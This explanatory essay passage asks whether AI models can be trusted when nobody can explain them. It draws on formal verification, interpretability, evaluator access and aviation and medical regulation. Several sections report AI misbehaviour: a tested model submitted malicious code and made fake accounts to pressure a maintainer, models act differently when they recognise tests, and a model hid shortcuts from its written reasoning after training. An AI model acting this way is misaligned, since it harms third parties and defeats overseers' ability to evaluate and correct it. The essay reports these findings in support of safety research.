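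Regehr established only that the repairs appeared to work, and wrote, "I don't care to try to understand a vibe coded C compiler." ("Vibe coding" means getting a program from an AI model without studying the code.) This is a sensible attitude to an experiment that nobody depends on. Lattner's company, by contrast, requires engineers to understand AI-written work as deeply as their own. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in commercial products, was uneasy about programmers releasing software they had never checked themselves, because "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done".

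### Proofs that AI models write

Programmers who do not read their code can ask for a proof about it instead. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, argues that AI has made proofs more necessary, because agents leave programmers with a poorer understanding of their own programs, and easier to produce, because agents can do much of the proving.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest attempt so far, in which Anthropic and a company called Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, it had taken people 20 person-years to verify the small seL4 kernel.

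The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watch for crashes. Each fuzz test has a short program that passes the data to the library. The team automatically turned these programs into formal specifications, in which the data could be anything up to a size limit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 such programs would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes. An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so testing could not cover every possibility.

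The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so, like the Sizewell comparison, they do not depend on the compiler being correct. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that they total about 180 million lines. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is thirty times the length of the proof that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would believe, but people only need to trust the proof checker and read the statement that it checked.

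OpenNET also reports that the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One bug, in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, made the program write past the end of its allotted memory on certain inputs. Earlier attempts to prove programs correct had also exposed mistakes, but they had required specialists.

For most of the libraries, however, Claude proved only that the program does not crash, so a library that decodes every picture upside down could pass. The team went further with zlib, a common compression format, and proved that the Linux kernel's code for it follows the published standard.

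A proof about a program also doesn't cover the software and hardware the program runs on. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a different, verified version of zlib written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The fuzzing exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on. Anthropic's proofs are similarly limited because they assume an accurate mathematical model of the processor and of Linux.

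Now that proofs take less effort, deciding what to prove is a larger part of the work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of that theorem, in 13 million lines. Nobody needs to read them to know what Claude proved, because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Specifications for software are rarely so short. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Anthropic's coding product used a couple of short prompts to have a model restate some code in formal terms, and got 16 sets of fixes. They welcome this as a way to find bugs, but point out that it doesn't prove the code correct, because somebody still has to choose the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells help with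 those choices, but Intel's engineers had also found that specifications were the weak point of their proofs.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification methods but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean very different things. A buyer should ask which property the supplier proved, for which version of the code, and under what assumptions.

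### What is new about the model itself

Nobody can write a comparable specification for an AI model. Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These help, but they describe good conduct in ordinary language, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a particular answer complies. A division has one correct result, but a request for advice about a difficult boss has many acceptable answers and no agreed way to tell them from bad ones. Without a precise specification, engineers have no theorem to prove, and the test oracle is often a person's judgment or another model's rating.

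A model's inputs are also far more varied, and this variety makes correctness harder to prove than the number of inputs does. If a model distinguishes 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens. Intel proved its arithmetic correct for more than 10⁴⁸ inputs, and could have handled more, because one short rule covers every case, but no such rule covers inputs as different as a poem, a legal question and a request to repair a program.

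The makers of a model cannot explain it either. Engineers choose the general structure of the network, the data and the training method. Training then adjusts billions of numbers in small steps, each time making the outputs slightly better by some measure. Nobody chose those numbers individually, so nobody has a design rationale for them. IBM did have rules for the tables in DES, although it took 17 years to publish them. Even if an AI company disclosed everything it knew, its customers still could not tell why the model gave a particular answer.

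Models are also replaced often. Three leading Claude models came out between September 2025 and February 2026, during He and colleagues' study, and the researchers could not separate the models' effects from the general rise in AI use. Strict proven-in-use rules would restart the count of operating hours with each new model. Compilers change often too, but their developers can read the differences between two versions line by line, whereas two models may differ in billions of numbers.

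Many earlier components were as hard to test as AI models. Engineers had no test oracle that could show whether a seismic package, a cipher or a random number generator such as Dual_EC_DRBG was sound. Almost no component in a computer can be tested exhaustively, so rejecting AI models for that reason would mean rejecting nearly all the other components too.

Experts in those fields usually had something besides test results to study. RANDU's flaw follows from its one-line formula, and cryptographers can attack a cipher's published design. Outsiders can download some AI models in full, and AI companies can examine their own, but the models consist of billions of numbers, which give a reader very little to reason with.

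### Models that recognize tests

Every reliability estimate based on testing, including the 3/*p* rule, assumes that a component behaves the same in a test as in use. People have broken this assumption on purpose. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in millions of its diesel cars detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the cheating by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road. In 2024 the organization behind a widely used set of computer speed tests disqualified more than 2,600 published results because Intel's compiler contained an optimization aimed at one of the test programs.

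In both cases engineers had written the special treatment into the code, where other engineers could find it. But an AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial and its training text includes descriptions of tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. In pairs containing one of each, the best model rated the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group. Those models are now well out of date. Recognizing a test when asked is also different from acting on that recognition, which would take another kind of experiment to measure.

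An accident occurred in July 2026 while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

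*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario with changes to find out whether the model had thought the project was part of an exercise. In some versions, the institute told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when the institute asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A test that only asked the model for its opinion would therefore have given a misleadingly good result.

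The replays show that a plain warning was not enough to prevent the attacks. They do not fully settle what the model believed, because it may not have accepted the statement that the person was real.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the newer models may behave better when a situation looks like a test. Probably both are true to some extent, and the attack rate alone does not reveal how much each contributes. Testers of division circuits never have this problem, because a circuit cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use.

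Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, as the Volkswagen researchers did by testing cars on the road, but the most realistic test of a dangerous ability such as hacking can hurt somebody. Testers can also try to interfere with the model's ability to recognize a test. In its 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described suppressing some of the model's internal signals that it was being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved moderately more often, which suggests that the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat better than it was.

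### Reasoning that models write out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. No compiler or processor gave developers such a convenient way to check it. But the written reasoning is also an output of the model, and training can change it without changing the behavior it describes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which engineers meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts in its tasks but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when part of it had just become harder to see.

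Google says it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and cites this run as one reason. Compiler developers know a milder form of the problem from validation suites, but a compiler does not learn to hide an error while still making it.

### How far interpretability has come

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model computes internally, and have partly succeeded so far. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of internal signals estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

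People could ask George, the veteran telephone engineer, why a signal came next and rely on his answer. The addition example shows why they cannot rely on a model's account of itself in the same way. The alternative was laborious, and the researchers wrote that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One difficulty was finding meaningful parts of a model to study. A neuron in a model combines many incoming numbers into one outgoing number. Researchers generally believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so that one might respond to both legal terms and names of fish. They therefore trained additional networks to separate the concepts, but this meant studying an approximation of the model.

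Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Counting positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one openly available language model have a single main role. A neuron might signal one concept with positive numbers and a different one with negative numbers. The next month, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

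If these findings hold for other models, researchers can examine the original parts directly, which should make explanations more reliable and easier to produce. But labelling each part would not explain how the whole model works. Shirriff could read every entry in the Pentium's table from photographs, but he needed the theory of SRT division to see which ones were wrong. No comparable theory exists for a language model, which has far more parts. By Cammarata's estimate, about a tenth of the neurons also have no single main function, and nobody knows whether the behaviour that matters most for safety depends on them.

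Interpretability also meets a demand that engineers did not make of earlier components. It is closest to inspection, but researchers have to work out what they are looking at, as Coe did with the Pentium. Intel's engineers already knew what Coe was reconstructing and could have confirmed it, whereas interpretability researchers have to test their explanations by experiment, for instance by changing a neuron's output and checking whether the model's answer changes as they predicted.

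### What outside evaluators may inspect

Until recently, independent evaluators mostly tested a model from the outside, often for a short time before its release. Two companies gave some of them more access in late 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

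OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is considerably more than most outsiders had in the earlier cases. Intel knew about the division error for months before its customers did, and evaluators inside the company might have made it harder for Intel to stay silent. But both companies chose their evaluators and negotiated the terms, whereas Britain's nuclear inspectorate had legal authority over Sizewell B, including the power to keep the reactor from running.

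Employee-like access to an AI company also reveals less than similar access to IBM or Intel would have, because the designers there could have explained the numbers in their tables. METR's staff can ask Anthropic's engineers how they trained a model, what it did in tests and what worried them, but they can't expect a full explanation of why the model gave a particular answer.

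## Whether reliable performance is enough without understanding

People who want to use a model that nobody can explain have to decide whether a record of good answers is enough. Philosophers debated the same question about computer simulations before today's language models existed. More recently, regulators in aviation and medicine have begun to specify what evidence they will accept.

### Trusting a process nobody can follow

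Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that people can be justified in believing a computed result even if they cannot follow the computation. They start from Humphreys's definition of opacity and treat the elements of a process as steps in an argument for its result. To check the argument, a person needs access to every step and enough time to go through them all. Someone who knows how a processor's circuits work could do this for a program that prints "hello world", but human time and memory are too limited to do it for a large simulation. Most scientific computing therefore cannot be fully transparent in this sense, whether or not it uses machine learning.

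Their alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a good cup comes from a reliable machine rather than from luck with an unreliable one, the next cup will probably be good too.

Somebody still has to show that the process is reliable, and Durán and Formanek name four kinds of evidence. The first combines verification, which checks that a program solves its equations correctly, with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models agree. The third is the track record of the techniques, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own. Expert judgement has to count for more in climate science, though, because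 data for validation are scarce.

Their example of robustness is a pair of epidemic simulations. One represented individual Italians and their contacts, while the other divided the population into geographical cells. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second put the share of people infected 5% to 10% higher because it assumed that people mix evenly. The agreement gives some reason to trust the simulations, but the researchers had given both the same starting conditions, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately built programs can share mistakes.

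The evidence for reliability may also come from an unreliable process. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, may start from a random arrangement of households, and researchers cannot trust its results if the random number generator is bad. Goldman's theory does not require anyone to justify the process. Durán and Formanek want reasons for trusting each method, but admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice it can end with a check against a known answer, which is how Ferrenberg's group found the faulty generators, but many uses of AI models have no known answer to check against.

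### A high score for a bad idea

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone does not make a model reliable. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". The network scored 0.954 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real pattern in the original photographs.

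Durán still considers the network unreliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted body of knowledge connects criminality with the distance between a person's eyes. Durán therefore looks beyond technical performance to whether a system fits established science and whether other researchers have debated and reproduced its results.

This verdict is right, but people need to understand crime to reach it, even if nobody understands the network. Knowing what the network was responding to would also have helped. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a university course on misleading uses of data, pointed out that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling slightly and the criminals did not.

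*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that when a doctor disagrees with a well-tested model, computational reliabilism can settle the disagreement only if one of them is demonstrably more reliable, which is rare and hard to establish. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) suggests assessing the person and the model as a team, which is a partial answer. If the team does better than either alone, that is one more sign of reliability, and the team's output gives people a reason to act that other evidence can override. This assessment would help a hospital decide whether to buy the model, but it does not tell the doctor what to believe about a particular patient.

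### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have often relied on treatments they could not explain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that they prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Treatments based on mistaken theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a theory of why they should work.

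London concludes that when people know little about causes, careful testing is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know a great deal about loads and materials, but doctors seldom understand causes that well. London would have regulators treat a medical model much like a drug, approving it for particular tasks after trials against current practice and discouraging untested uses.

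One disputed case is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than average, and they did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer a model they could read and correct. London replied that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is a fair point about the model's purpose, but the researchers had learned of the pattern from a readable set of rules trained on the same records, and a hospital that only compared predictions with past deaths would have found nothing wrong.

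London's critics include Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, who respond in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) to the charge that insisting on interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. In an invented example, doctors working alone detect 80 of every 100 tumours, a black box detects 95, and an interpretable model detects 90. If doctors follow the black box half the time and otherwise rely on themselves, they will detect about 87. If they follow the interpretable model nine times in ten, they will detect 89. However, doctors may come to trust a black box that keeps being right. Finding out which system works better in practice requires measuring what happens to patients when doctors use each one, and London also recommends trials of that kind.

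### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, denies that people usually have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Developers often explain an opaque model by building a simpler one that imitates its outputs. Rudin objects that the imitation may reach the same answers in a different way. American courts, for example, use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica built a model that reproduced COMPAS's results and showed racial bias. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* recounts that ProPublica's model could not establish that COMPAS reached its estimates the same way, and that the program's owner keeps the method secret.

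Rudin would instead use a model that people can read from the start. One example predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts that no one else will be rearrested in that time. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check whether the court applied them correctly, and a judge who thinks it unfair to count someone's age or sex can see where the rules do that.

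Simple rules can compete with complicated models because many models often fit the same data about equally well. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes searching among these models for ones that are also readable and fair. It cites evidence that readable models can be highly accurate, particularly on data arranged in a table, such as ages and numbers of arrests.

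*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with a company's proprietary model, which rated the air as good in places where residents were finding ash on their cars. The residents could recognize the error without knowing anything about the model, but someone deciding whether to grant bail has no such immediate check.

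Critics object that "readable" is a vague standard. *No silver bullet* points out that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and a decision tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* adds that interpretable models cannot adequately handle many real problems. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a letter or repair a program. Readable models also take more specialist work to build. A court choosing a risk score has good reason to follow Rudin's advice, but a company choosing a coding agent cannot.

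*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation of an opaque model can help doctors understand how it behaves and make fewer mistakes when they use it. Researchers can test that claim by giving the explanations to some doctors and not others. But a useful approximation would not have settled the argument over COMPAS, because people wanted to know what the program actually did.

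### When conditions change

Computational reliabilism and London's argument both assume that good past performance will continue. A 2018 study of a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays shows how this assumption can fail. According to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, the model did very well at first but much worse on images from elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize an X-ray machine in an intensive care unit, where most patients were at high risk. Durán gives a similar warning about IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors.

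*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a model that cosmologists trained on simulated galaxies. It could estimate the density of matter in a whole simulated universe to within 10% from a single galaxy. But it failed on galaxies from a different simulation program, and a model trained on that program's galaxies failed on the first program's. Because the models were opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which learned patterns were specific to one program.

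The paper nevertheless defends using an opaque model if researchers train it on a wide range of physical possibilities, track any biases they introduce, and test it first on something they have already measured in another way. When they apply it beyond familiar cases, they should trust its results only if independent methods agree.

A search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble telescope met most of these conditions. Researchers trained a model on 1,488 asteroid trails marked by volunteers, and it found 2,487 more. Astronomers confirmed 1,701 of these. Nearly a third of the finds remained unconfirmed, but this did little harm because the astronomers could look at each picture without needing to know how the model recognized a trail.

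Opacity caused far more trouble in simulations of the gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Astronomers compared the simulations with eleven observed properties. After they ran the most promising simulations for longer, none matched all eleven. They could not tell whether the physics was incomplete, a measurement was wrong or the calculation was too coarse. People can often manage without understanding a component while it works and they can check its output, but when it fails they need that understanding to decide what to repair.

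### Mistakes that nobody can check in time

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* starts from a presumption against using opaque systems in war because a mistaken air strike hurts people, unlike a mistaken picture of a black hole. When a camera system wrongly labels an unarmed person as a threat, a soldier reviewing the video can see the mistake, but if the system also controls a weapon, it may fire before anyone has looked.

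The paper makes an exception for a commander who would otherwise face more decisions than one person can make well. Such a commander might let an opaque system shoot down incoming missiles and drones, but nothing else. The commander should still use it only if they know roughly what mistakes it makes and how serious they can be. A person could gain this modest understanding from good test reports and experience with the system.

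An exhausted commander is badly placed to judge whether to hand over control. The paper acknowledges this, and also the tendency to trust machines too much. Its remedies include training, rest and withholding such systems from people with poor judgement. Settling the limits before a battle, when nobody is tired, would probably be safer still.

Blackman draws a similar distinction in a 2025 review of the arguments about medical AI. Blackman is persuaded by the case against black boxes that act on their own, but does not think it extends to every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

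### Asking the makers for their reasons

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that critics of black boxes focus too much on mechanisms. People build a system for a purpose, choose its data and decide that it works well enough to use. They can explain those decisions even if they cannot trace a particular output. An advertising company may not know why one person saw one advertisement, but it knows what the system is for and measures whether people click. Kroll therefore holds the people in control responsible for a system's inscrutability and considers using an inadequate system malpractice.

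This resembles the demand for a design rationale, but it concerns the whole system rather than the numbers inside it. Páez (2019) objects in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that a true account of a black box's design and purpose neither explains its specific decisions nor creates trust. Kroll would reply that explaining single decisions is a poor safeguard because it cannot show whether a lender treats a whole group unfairly. That may satisfy a regulator, but it will not satisfy an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

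One of Kroll's own examples shows why mechanisms still matter. A credit model might learn that well-dressed people are more likely to repay their loans. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model, since nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. But the reviewers first have to discover that the model relies on clothes, either by inspecting it or by thinking of the right experiment. Kroll's approach is also better suited to systems with one job. The maker of a general-purpose language model cannot judge in advance whether it is adequate for every customer's purpose, so customers have to judge some of this themselves.

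Makers may also refuse to disclose their choices, sometimes arguing that secrecy keeps a system safe. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) compare this with a much older argument in computer security. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy captured the system. Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a design can slow an attacker. But the flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, and secrecy gives the designers false confidence and keeps others from learning from their mistakes. Security researchers now commonly report a flaw privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish.

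Hall and colleagues recommend similar habits for AI. Developers should state what a system does not guarantee as well as what it does, and invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Public safeguards matter most when people cannot avoid a technology, such as systems that make automated decisions about them, because they cannot protect themselves by choosing another product.

The comparison is weaker for publishing a model itself. The designers of AES could publish everything because users rely for their security on a secret key that they can change. A model has no comparable key, and if someone finds a way to misuse a published model, its makers cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. But Hall and colleagues do not call for disclosing every detail, and this objection does not justify hiding test results or known failures.

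### What regulators ask for

Aviation and medical regulators mostly ask for evidence about data and performance. They also ask some questions about a model's internals, but do not require a complete explanation of how it reaches its answers.

Under DO-178C, developers of the most critical aircraft software trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody can do this for a neural network, because no group of its weights corresponds to a requirement. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that set out an alternative called learning assurance. In November 2025, it issued its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them.

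Learning assurance for a camera system that helps pilots find the runway would work roughly as follows. The developer first defines the operating conditions, including weather, light and distance, and shows that the training data represent them. It keeps separate data for the final tests. It must then provide evidence that the model will work on new images and that small changes to an image will not disrupt its output. The developer must also check the model again after adapting it to the aircraft's computer, since that step can introduce new errors.

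In its guidance, EASA also asks for explanations suited to the people who need them. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to work out why a system behaved as it did, while a pilot needs something brief and relevant to the task. But EASA expects that developers will not always be able to explain a system well enough. They then have to limit the remaining risk in another way, for example with a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions or a conventional backup like the one at Sizewell B.

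The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not set rules. It distinguishes models that developers freeze before use from models that keep learning in service, and it favours starting with lower-risk uses. The agency also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility belongs to the people who design and operate it.

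In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance for medical devices that covers a model's internals more directly. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model's inputs, structure and training. This information could help another team build a similar model, but it would not explain why the model marked a particular scan as suspicious. The rest of the evidence concerns performance. Manufacturers should test the model on patients whose data they did not use in development, report results separately for different groups, and plan how to monitor the device in use. Testing at hospitals that did not supply training data could have exposed the model that recognized an X-ray machine.

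The FDA also allows for frequent updates. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a plan that lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Unlike a strict proven-in-use argument, the authorization remains valid after each update that passes the agreed tests, so safety depends heavily on whether those tests would reveal a new fault.

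Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, provided that the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. Developers of other software can help doctors with this review by describing the method, the data and the supporting studies in plain language. Such a description can give doctors enough understanding to judge whether a recommendation suits a patient, even if they cannot follow the model's calculations.
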